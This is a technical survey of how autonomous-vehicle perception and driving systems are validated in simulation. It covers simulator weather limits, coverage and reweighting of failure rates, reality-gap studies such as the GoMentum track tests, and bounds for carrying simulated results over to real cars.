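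In CARLA, the settings for clouds, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, according to Scenic's documentation. The wind setting moves clouds, raindrops and plants but doesn't affect the car's physics. By this account, turning up the rain doesn't make the road slippery, so a closed-loop test in "heavy rain" checks whether a braking system can cope with harder camera images, but only with dry-road grip.

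The rain setting also makes no difference to the simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. CARLA traces straight rays to the nearest surface, and fog and raindrops don't affect them, as *Beam Prediction Based on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Its researchers therefore calculated the effect of fog themselves. A pulse that returns with intensity I₀ in clear air returns with

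I = I₀ · e^(−2αR)

in fog, where R is the distance to the object and α measures how thick the fog is. The 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. With α = 0.01 per metre and an object 100 m away, 13.5% of the intensity is left. They also added false points wherever the fog itself would reflect more light than the object. Without these corrections, a foggy scene in CARLA is a clear-weather test for the lidar.

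Simulated rain may not look like real rain in camera images. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compared heavy rain in CARLA 0.9.14 with a photograph of real rain. The real streaks were thin and light grey, while the simulated ones were much more pronounced, so the team rebuilt the effect.

A broad name can also stand for a very narrow range. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, the conversion code turns "daytime" into 12:00 and "nighttime" into 22:00, so 2,000 variants of a night-time crash all take place at 22:00. Dawn and dusk never occur, and tests with only these two settings would not have revealed TaxiNet's poor performance in the early morning.

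### Measuring coverage and looking for what is missing

Engineers often measure coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. They divide each parameter into ranges, called bins, and report the share of bins, or combinations of bins, that at least one test has reached.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that the division into bins is arbitrary. If the TaxiNet runway had been divided into stretches of 500 m, a single run starting at 1,100 m would have counted as covering the stretch from 1,000 to 1,500 m, including the crossing where the plane left the runway. They also object that the failure rate remains unknown even at 100% coverage, because coverage records which bins the tests reached, not how often the system fails in them.

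Coverage is harder to measure when the simulator is a neural network that generates the driving scenes and reacts to the vehicle under test, because it may not generate the scene the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that produces a daytime scene with only vehicles. It therefore tracks separately the bins that the tester requested, the bins that occurred in the runs, and the bins with valid evidence. Evidence is valid if it is plausible, not a duplicate, and not the result of a generator fault.

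Suppose a tester requests 10 combinations of conditions and the generator produces 8 of them. In 2 of the 8, every run contains a glitch, such as a car appearing from nowhere. Requested coverage is then 100%, realised coverage 80% and valid coverage 60%. In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to a real generator, covering two driving systems and six descriptions of conditions. They counted 304 as fully realised and 56 as partially realised. On a separate set of routes, the generator fully realised 74 of 80 requests.

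Cui and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. Testing may stop when new runs add little valid coverage, reveal almost no new kinds of failure and leave little uncertainty about the failure rate. The tester sets each threshold and defines the bins. If the tester defined no bin for wet roads, the toy detector would reach 100% valid coverage and meet every condition for stopping.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests subdividing bins until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a bin. If two batches of scenes from the same bin give clearly different failure rates, the bin is too coarse, and some feature it ignores must be affecting the result. He admits that nobody can subdivide this way systematically with realistic resources. The criterion also works only if the missing feature varies. In the toy simulator the road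 is always dry, so batches from the same bin give the same result and the bins look adequate. Recorded driving is better for this check because the road surface can vary.

Other tools try to find what failures in existing images have in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that earlier methods mostly grouped the images by similarity or combined attributes from a fixed list. It instead uses a language model to propose explanations, including ones about how objects relate to each other. A second model finds the objects that fit each explanation, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. Such a tool can add features that nobody had listed, but only if some of the images show them.

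In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) try to depend less on lists of objects, which can never be complete. They describe the usual step from a catalogue of conditions to concrete tests as unstructured and complete only in theory. They divide the conditions into small sections, use plain boxes of different sizes in place of specific obstacles, and record whether the vehicle stops or crashes. Colour and texture also matter, though, so a plain box is a poor test of whether a network can pick out an orange vehicle behind orange cones.

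The experts Song and colleagues interviewed described several ways to add scenarios, but they reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

### From ranges to likelihoods

A range of values is enough for a search or a proof. A failure rate also needs the likelihood of each value. Suppose a detector fails in 2% of clear scenes and 20% of rainy ones. If half of the test scenes are rainy, its failure rate in the test is

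0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

If rain makes up 5% of real driving, the rate on the road is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

In a place where it rains during 20% of driving, the same detector's average rate would be 5.6%. Its rates of 2% in dry weather and 20% in rain can be used for other places, but the average depends on how often it rains.

Wiesbrock gives a similar example with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by reweighting, that is, multiplying the accuracy for each class by its real share and adding the products.

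Zhao and colleagues make the same point more generally. They treat the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, as a range without likelihoods. Adding a distribution over that range gives what software engineers call an operational profile. The probability of failure is then the total probability, under that distribution, of the scenes on which the system fails.

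The weather calculation requires the real share of each class, and the failure rate within each class must be the same on the road as in the test. Suppose the detector fails in 5% of scenes with light rain and 35% of scenes with heavy rain, and the test contains equal numbers of both. That gives the 20% used above. If 90% of real rain is light, the failure rate in rain is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%, and the overall rate is 2.3% instead of 2.9%. A vague or misleading parameter is most harmful when failure rates are carried over from the test to the road, because the simulator's "rain" class may contain different scenes from real rain.

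The classes also have to cover all of the driving. If 1% of it takes place in snow and was never tested, the snow can add between zero and one percentage point, so the overall rate lies between 2.9% and 3.9%. This bound helps only with gaps that somebody has noticed.

When several parameters matter together, testers need to know how often their values occur in combination. If rain makes up 5% of driving and night 30%, rainy nights could make up anything from 0% to 5%. If a detector fails on half of all rainy nights, they could add anything from 0 to 2.5 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Specifying the probability of every combination soon becomes unmanageable, so engineers using Wiesbrock's method supply only the share of each feature and simple rules that link features, such as how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then computes a full distribution that fits them.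 The rules are still estimates, but Wiesbrock reports that in his experiments even rough statistical models were significantly better than choosing combinations without regard to how common they are.

Each rate also needs enough runs. With 500 clear and 500 rainy scenes, the standard error of the 2.9% estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the clear scenes because they have 19 times the weight. With 950 clear and 50 rainy scenes, the same proportions as in real driving, it would be about 0.5 points. Testing the extra rainy scenes therefore reduces accuracy only slightly here, and it produces about 100 rainy failures to study instead of 10. To reweight the results afterwards, the engineers have to record the class of every run, including the successful ones.

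Researchers disagree about how much weight the average deserves. Wiesbrock argues that a single failure does not make an AI system defective, because every such system sometimes errs and only statistics can show how good it is. Zhao and colleagues also warn against simply counting the faults a search finds. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing many of them would hardly make a system safer. But a low average does not make it acceptable for a system to always fail in a rare condition. A detector that is wrong in 0.1% of scenes may be acceptable if its errors are scattered, but not if it misses every pedestrian on wet roads at dusk.

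### Whether the list can ever be complete

A sceptic would say that no list of parameters can be complete, because new things keep appearing on the roads. Wiesbrock agrees that nobody can list every driving situation, and the experts interviewed by Song and colleagues found rare or previously unseen situations hard to anticipate. If the sceptic is right, a proof over Θ may always leave out situations that occur on the road.

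One alternative is to test on real roads, which samples θ and ω together and in the right proportions without anyone having to specify them. However, the paper on the crash-report pipeline cites an estimate that an automated car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Every change to the software also casts doubt on the results from earlier miles.

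Seshia and colleagues answer differently in their 2016 white paper. They accept that the environment model will be incomplete and propose writing down the assumptions it depends on. These assumptions should be enough to guarantee the requirement, and the system should be able to check them while it is running. Ideally they would also be as weak as possible, so that the system can operate in many conditions, but an assumption that is easy to check may have to be stronger than necessary. For the toy detector, the weakest assumption is that the road's wetness stays below 0.57, which a car may have no way of measuring. "It has not rained today" is much easier to check, although it keeps the car off some damp roads that the detector could handle.

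Other people can read a written list of this kind and point out its errors. For example, someone might notice that it doesn't mention wet roads and ask for a test. The list can also grow: one of the interviewed testers described continually adding scenarios from road data, and Seshia and colleagues likewise want engineers to keep gathering data and updating their models.

The reply does not remove the sceptic's main worry, because nobody can monitor an assumption that nobody has thought of. The engineers who proved the toy detector correct would not have listed "the road is dry" as an assumption, because it had not occurred to them that the road could be wet. They would have discovered the assumption through a failure, either in a simulator with more realistic rain or on a real street. A growing list of assumptions prevents known failures from recurring unnoticed, but it gives no estimate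 of how many unknown ones remain.

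## Do failures found in simulation occur in reality?

The toy detector's failure on wet roads stayed hidden because its simulator never rendered a wet road. A simulator may also render everything on its list of parameters but do so inaccurately, and the failures it produces may then come from the rendering. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not recur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when the real system has failures that the simulator does not expose.

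A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one of the following: sensor data similarity, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore cannot show that reducing the difference in images, for example, also made the test verdicts more reliable.

### Sources of the gap

**Sensor rendering.** A simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that simulators often leave out motion sensor drift, reflected GPS signals and delay. Camera position matters too. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), detectors trained on one vehicle's camera layout and tested on another's lost an average of 19.6% of their mean average precision, although both sets of images were simulated. A test could therefore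 produce failures just because its virtual cameras are slightly misplaced.

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a real vehicle repeated a spinning turn that a controller had learned in simulation. Peak sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, was 87.6° on the real vehicle and about 85° in simulation. Peak rotation speed was 40° per second on the real vehicle and 208° per second in simulation. Simulated physics can therefore lead to the right conclusion about one requirement and the wrong conclusion about another in the same run.

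On a real vehicle, the network runs on a small computer while the car keeps moving. In an interview with Song and colleagues, one tester said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for that computer. Tests by Nascimento and colleagues showed that delay can be dangerous in itself.

Tests can be non-deterministic, giving different results when engineers repeat them. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not count this as part of the gap between simulation and reality, because two simulated runs can also differ from each other. But it makes the gap harder to measure. If two runs of the same simulation end a metre apart, a one-metre difference between a simulated and a real run is little evidence of a gap.

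If the pedestrian on the test track sets off a second later than in the simulation, the two tests cover different scenes, and a disagreement between their results does not show that the simulator is inaccurate.

### The GoMentum track tests

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated failures with a real car's behaviour at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They scanned the site with lidar and cameras to build a 3D model of it for the LGSVL driving simulator. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, which also drove the simulated car. Apollo finds obstacles by running neural networks on lidar data, so simulated lidar returns mattered more in this study than rendered images.

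In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program uniformly sampled the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The test required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to always stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.

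VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 26 of them (2%) violated the requirement. When the researchers plotted the margin against the parameters, most of the failures formed one cluster. Others occurred when the pedestrian started late, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce those. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that had passed but lay close to failures in the plot (M1, M2 and M3), and two that had passed and had only safe runs around them (S1 and S2).

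On the track, a motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. The table shows the smallest distance in each of the 23 reported runs.

| Case | Simulation (m) | Track runs (m) | Unsafe track runs |
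|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe, while five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 (62.5%) were unsafe. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 24% to 91%, so these runs are too few to show whether failures found in simulation usually recur in reality. One of the five unsafe runs missed the limit by only 6 cm.

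The simulator did identify dangerous cases. If its results had been uninformative, the six unsafe runs would have been spread at random over the 23 runs, and the chance of five or more falling on F1 and F2 would have been about 0.9%. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, but they were repeats of a few cases, and F1 and F2 came from the same cluster, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The unsafe run of M3 was a very near miss, with a minimum distance of 1.94 m, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. The simulated distance was no cause for concern, since it was larger than the one for S1, which the researchers had classed as robustly safe. They had doubted M3 only because of its neighbours in the plot. S1 came within 0.29 m of violating the requirement in one run.

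The researchers replayed the recordings to find the likely causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo's planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only one run, the first of F1, involved a perception failure. Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car, which had braked at first, kept inching forward and hit the dummy in the study's only collision. The results are fair evidence that simulation can find situations that make a whole driving system behave unsafely, but a single run is almost no evidence about whether perception errors found in simulation also occur in reality.

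To remove the effect of releasing the dummy by hand, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position logs, worked out when the pedestrian had actually moved, and simulated each run again five times with those values. The simulated cars still took different paths from the real one, by several metres or seconds at the worst point. They turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator modelled the slight uphill slope imprecisely. The starting positions also differed slightly, because Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator. The five repeats differed from one another too. LGSVL is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

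### Comparing two simulators, or a small car and its copy

Track tests with a full-size car are expensive, so researchers have also looked for cheaper comparisons. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, asked whether two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, give the same results. They tested a system that warns the driver about pedestrians, using scenes in which one pedestrian crosses a straight road. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had not detected them.

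Of the 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in the remaining 45 they did, but the system detected the pedestrian. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in motion. Of the 236 scenarios that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan.

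The safe scenarios transferred just as unevenly. Of PreScan's 171, 38 became unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while all 164 of Pro-SiVIC's stayed safe in PreScan. Judged against Pro-SiVIC, PreScan would look like a poor simulator that raises many false alarms and misses some failures, but Pro-SiVIC would look good judged against PreScan. Neither is reality, so the comparison shows only that at least one of them must often be wrong.

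The connection between a simulator and the system under test can also distort results. The warning system missed about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that the lost messages then had no effect on the results.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a real 1:16 scale model car on an 11 m track with its digital copy. The researchers tested three driving networks on the track and in simulation while distorting the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. Of the 285 combinations, 58% were equally severe in both settings, 27% were more severe on the real car and 15% were more severe in simulation. With adversarial images, which an attacker designs to mislead the network, 16 of the 36 combinations were more severe in simulation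 and none were more severe on the real car.

The same study gives one of the few direct counts of failures that simulation missed. Of 86 distorted runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car. Differences between the networks may explain some of these failures, because the researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the real car. A network that learned less from its training laps would fail more often even if the simulator were perfect. The agreement between simulation and reality also depends on which quantity testers compare. The steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two settings, but the cars' positions on the track did not.

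More recent work uses disagreement between simulators to direct the search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran several simulators at once during the search and found more of the failures they agree on than a search in one simulator did. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a simple simulator with a more realistic one and uses the realistic one wherever it predicts that the two will disagree.

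### The same scene, recorded and rendered

The most direct comparison for a perception component is to run one fixed network on a real recording and on an artificial version of the same scene. Neural rendering has made this possible for ordinary street scenes. A neural radiance field (NeRF), a model fitted to photographs of a place, can produce views from positions where no camera stood.

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) fitted such models to 111 recorded drives but held back some of the frames. They then rendered those frames and ran three car-and-pedestrian detectors on the real and rendered versions. The last column of the table compares the two sets of detections with each other. Identical sets would score 100.

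| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, rendered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed equally well on real images, but BEVFormer performed much better on rendered ones. The gap between real and simulated performance therefore depends on the detector as well as the renderer, so a single measurement for a simulator does not apply to every component.

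These were also the easiest views to render, because they lay between frames the rendering model had seen. In a closed-loop test, however, the car leaves the recorded path. When the researchers moved the camera 2 m sideways, BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5, even after they had retrained it to cope with rendering faults. No real photographs exist from the shifted position, so part of that drop may occur because the scene is harder to perceive from there.

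Retraining on images with rendering faults narrowed the gap between scores on real and rendered images. FCOS3D's score on renderings rose from 13.5 to 23.5 when its training included rendered frames, while its score on real images fell by one point. The tests then apply to the retrained detector, so the vehicle has to use that version too.

*WorldLens* (2025) applies the same idea to video from generative models. It takes perception networks trained on real recordings, runs them on the generated video, and treats the loss of accuracy as the gap. This loss can come from errors by the network or by the generator. If the generator puts a car in the wrong place, the network may correctly report what the video shows and still be marked wrong.

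A network can give the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy while relying on different features in each. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steering network that chooses the same angle for both images, but relies on lane markings in the real one and on faults in the rendered sky in the synthetic one. A test in which the lane markings fade would then give different results in simulation and in reality.

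To detect this, the researchers look for the smallest change to an image that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and map where in the image the change falls. They do this for the real image and its synthetic counterpart, then measure how much the two maps differ. They tested ten image generators and three fixed networks on matching pairs from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and a virtual copy of it. Pairs with similar pictures or similar outputs did not reliably have similar maps. The method did detect a difference that the researchers had planted and that did not show in the outputs. They acknowledge that the method is noisy and sensitive to its settings, and the results cover only this one set of roads.

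Lindström and colleagues, by contrast, found that two measures of visual similarity closely tracked the agreement between detections. The two findings are compatible because this one concerns what the network outputs and the other concerns what it relies on. Visual similarity can be a rough guide for engineers who only need the detections to match on these scenes, but it is a weaker guide for scenes that differ from them.

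### Checking for failures that exist only in simulation

The scene behind each simulated failure is known, so engineers can check the failure by recreating that scene under more realistic conditions. One run is often not enough. F1, for example, was unsafe in two of its four track runs. If a case fails on half of its real runs, a single run will miss the failure half the time, while four runs will all miss it once in 16 times.

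Using a second simulator is the cheapest check, and *Simulator Ensembles* recommends it at least for the final list of failures. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than a track test, because both may leave out the same real-world condition, such as a dirty lens.

Engineers can also look for a similar scene in recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds the labelled real images a given Scenic program could have produced, so that engineers can run the detector on them. Kim and colleagues tested only the search. Among 700 street images, it found 58 with a pedestrian in an intersection, 2 in which the camera car drove against the traffic, and none in which another car cut in from the right. Eight of the 58 were false matches caused by errors in the data set's labels.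 The labels recorded only the position, heading and type of each object, so the search could not have picked out, for example, cars of one colour.

Another check is whether the component could recognise the artificial object at all. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts obstacles into real photographs and tests whether driving models react to them. A standard detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images, so it is unlikely that the driving models simply failed to see it. The detector is a different network from the driving models, though, so a second test provides stronger evidence. When the researchers changed only the stated motion of the camera car, the models that work from a single frame also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles.

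### Checking for real failures that simulation misses

Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the simulated passes, which are far more numerous. Suppose the GoMentum rates held for the whole scenario. Of 1,000 simulated cases, 980 would pass and 20 would fail. On the track, about 65 of the passes (1 in 15) and about 12 of the failures (5 in 8) would be unsafe. More than four fifths of the unsafe track runs would then come from cases that passed in simulation.

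The rate of 1 in 15 is probably too high for an ordinary passing case, because the researchers chose three of the five passing cases for being close to failures. But even at a tenth of that rate, passing cases would account for about a third of the real failures.

Measuring such a low rate takes many runs. By the 3/n rule, engineers must run about 450 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 150 fail there. At 25 runs per half-day, this takes nine days for one pedestrian at one intersection. Running each of the roughly 26 simulated failures four times would take about two days.

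Engineers can reduce testing on the real car by repeating only the simulated passes in which the network was most uncertain. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty with a common method, randomly switching off parts of the network in simulation and measuring how much its answers varied. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 simulated passes on the real car would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. This works only if the network is also uncertain in simulation, which it may not be if the simulator leaves out whatever causes the failure.

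Paired recordings make it easier to look for real failures that simulation missed, because each frame shows whether the detector erred on the real image, the rendered one or both. Published scores seldom separate these cases. Lindström and colleagues calculate their agreement score in both directions and average the results. All three detectors did worse on the renderings, so most of the disagreement probably comes from errors that occur only there, but the average does not show how many errors on real images the renderings failed to reproduce.

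Generated video also shows too little variety in what might happen next. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) gave eleven video models the beginnings of 200 real drives and compared 35,200 generated continuations, an average of 16 per model and drive, with what actually happened. If a model's continuations were as varied as real traffic, the real gap to the car ahead would lie outside the range of all 16 in about 2 of 17 drives. All eleven models underestimated the uncertainty, so a driving system tested on their continuations would encounter too few of the unusual events that occur in real traffic.

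Another approach starts from a real failure and checks whether the simulator reproduces it. This directly finds failures the simulator misses, but it needs real failures, and ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that nuScenes, a large public collection of drives, has only a handful of frames in which a car is still moving at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path. Controlled tests on real roads could supply more, but *DriveE2E* (2025), a set of simulated copies of real intersections, includes none, because real traffic never repeats itself and controlling it would endanger other road users.

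Some real failures have no simulated counterpart. Lindström and colleagues excluded drives at night and in heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. If a detector misses a car in the spray behind a lorry, there is no paired rendering to check for the same error.

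## Carrying a simulated result over to the real system

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases at GoMentum and repeated seven on the real track. To conclude how the other 1,287 would turn out there, engineers need an argument that links simulation to reality. They can bound how far a real run can differ from its simulation, search real recordings for the simulated scene, or use a few real runs to correct the average result of many simulated ones.

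### A bound on the difference

Take the GoMentum requirement, which says that the distance between the car and the pedestrian must always exceed 2.5 m. Let d_sim(t) and d_real(t) be that distance at time t in a simulated and a real run of the same scene, and suppose that the two never differ by more than δ. The simulated margin ρ is the smallest value of d_sim(t) − 2.5, so at every moment

d_real(t) − 2.5 ≥ d_sim(t) − δ − 2.5 ≥ ρ − δ.

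If the simulated margin ρ is greater than δ, the real run meets the requirement. For example, with a margin of 3 m and a δ of 1 m, the real car stays at least 4.5 m from the pedestrian. If the margin is below −δ, the real run fails. If it is between −δ and δ, the real run could pass or fail.

The same reasoning applies to a perception component. Suppose that TaxiNet's estimate from a rendered image is always within 0.1 m of its estimate from the real one, and that the requirement allows an error of 0.5 m. An error of less than 0.4 m in simulation is then enough to show that the real error meets the requirement. A car detector is harder to bound because it can find a car in one image and miss it in the other, and a small δ can't cover that difference.

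The main premise is that the bound δ holds for scenes that nobody has run on the real system. Engineers don't need the bound for scenes they have run, because they already know the result.

### Allowing for differences in timing

Comparing two runs moment by moment exaggerates some harmless differences. Suppose the real car pulls away half a second later than the simulated one, then follows the same path at 10 m/s and stops in the same place. The two cars can be 5 m apart at the same moment, although they differ only in when they start.

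Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a measure that allows for this. A retiming r stretches some parts of one run's timeline and compresses others, without changing the order of events. The Skorokhod distance between runs x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| ).

The first term is the greatest shift in time, and the second is the greatest remaining difference in value. For the late car, shifting the timeline by half a second removes the difference in position, so the distance is at most 0.5. A shift of about 0.45 seconds leaves a gap of about 0.45 m, which lowers this bound to about 0.45. The formula weights a second and a metre equally, but engineers can choose other weights.

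Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if two runs lie within δ of each other and one satisfies a requirement, the other satisfies a relaxed version of it. A limit on a value loosens by as much as that value can change when its inputs change by δ. A time window grows by 2δ at each end, because the event that opens it and the event that must follow can each shift by up to δ. If δ is 0.2 and the real brakes must engage within 1 second of an obstacle appearing, the simulated brakes must engage within 0.6 seconds.

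### What the GoMentum distances allow

Fremont and colleagues applied this measure to the four track runs with accurate position logs, comparing each with its five repeat simulations. The average Skorokhod distance for each run was between 5.05 and 10.88. The largest simulated margin among the seven cases was 3.45 m, for S2, which is less than the smallest measured distance, so no guarantee follows for any of the cases. The researchers likewise conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

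The required margin is larger than this comparison suggests, because the figures cover only the car's trajectory. If the pedestrian moves exactly as simulated, at 1 m/s, and the car arrives δ seconds early, the pedestrian can be δ metres from where the simulated car met them. The car's own position can also be off by δ metres, so the distance between car and pedestrian can change by 2δ metres. The margin would therefore have to exceed 10.1 m even for the best of the four runs.

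Even the five repeat simulations of the first F1 run differed from one another by 3.67 on average, more than the largest margin.

A less strict bound could limit only how much closer the real car gets to the pedestrian than the simulated car does, since a real car that stays farther away does no harm. The 23 track runs don't support that version either. In the first run of M3, the real car came 3.91 m closer than the simulated one, so a one-sided δ that covers every run would also have to exceed every simulated margin. The scenes could still be safe, as both track runs of S2 were, but the bound could not have predicted that.

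Fremont and colleagues also report the average deviation over each run, which ranged from 0.90 to 1.39. These averages are smaller than several of the margins, but they can't replace the Skorokhod distance in the argument, because a car that is close to its simulated path on average can still stray far enough at one moment to hit someone.

### A bound that covers untested scenes

Deshmukh and colleagues define the distance between two systems as the largest distance between their runs over all inputs. Testing gives only a lower bound, because an untested input may produce a larger difference. Their tool therefore searches for inputs that increase the difference between the two systems' runs, much as VerifAI searches for low margins. In one of their case studies, two models that differed only in how they solved the equations of motion deviated enough to break a requirement on how quickly the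 system settles. If one of the systems is a real car, each step of the search requires a run on a track.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single δ with a function that bounds the difference between simulated and real motion separately for each state and control command. The bounds hold across the whole state space with a stated probability, and engineers can tighten part of the bound by drawing more samples from the simulator, which takes few resources. For a car that steers by camera, engineers would still need a bound on how differently the network responds to rendered and real images.

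### Finding the scene in real recordings

The algorithm of Kim and colleagues, which finds real images that a Scenic program could have produced, reads only the images' labels. Take this program:

```
weather = Uniform('sunny', 'rainy')
ego = Car on road
lead = Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 20)
require (distance from lead to intersection) > 10
```

A label matches if some choice of the program's random values reproduces it. The algorithm checks this with a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. It takes one feature at a time, in an order that respects their dependencies:

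1. Does the camera car's labelled position lie on the road?
2. Does its heading fit the direction of the road there?
3. Is there a distance between 5 and 20 m that puts the other car at its labelled position?
4. Does the other car's heading fit?
5. Does the label satisfy the `require` condition?

After each step, the algorithm replaces the program's expression with the labelled value, which keeps later formulas short. If any step fails, the algorithm rejects that way of matching the program's cars to the labelled ones. If the program places two cars relative to the same unlabelled spot on a kerb, the algorithm has to solve for both cars together, because each car might fit some spot even when no single spot fits both.

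The phrase `ahead of` puts the second car exactly on a line in front of the first, so a real car 30 cm to one side would not match the program. Kim and colleagues suggest writing label noise into the program, and their test programs use ranges, such as headings within 15° of the road's direction.

The match considers only features that appear in both the program and the label. The nuScenes labels used in the search don't record the weather, so the algorithm ignores the first line of the program above. If a detector failed only in simulated rain, the search would also return sunny images, and success on those would be weak evidence about the failure. The match also ignores probability, so a scene that the program almost never produces counts as much as a typical one.

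An image may contain more objects than the program mentions, so the algorithm has to try different ways of pairing the program's objects with those in the image. For a program with three other cars and an image with ten, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 pairings. The algorithm skips any that extend a partial pairing already known to fail, but its running time still grew exponentially with the number of objects. When the researchers supplied the pairing, the running time grew roughly linearly.

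The search was tested on 700 nuScenes images with at most four objects each. Three people were asked to look for the same five scenarios by eye, and the table counts an image as found by them only if all three chose it.

| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing across the road or towards the camera car | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the camera car's path in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
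| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two-lane road with two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm returned every image that the people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Of those, 12 were correct matches that the people had missed. The other 8, all in the pedestrian scenario, were wrong because of bad labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when they were on the pavement. About 88% of the returned images were correct. The algorithm needed 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour for all five, so at this scale it improved accuracy and saved labour but not time.

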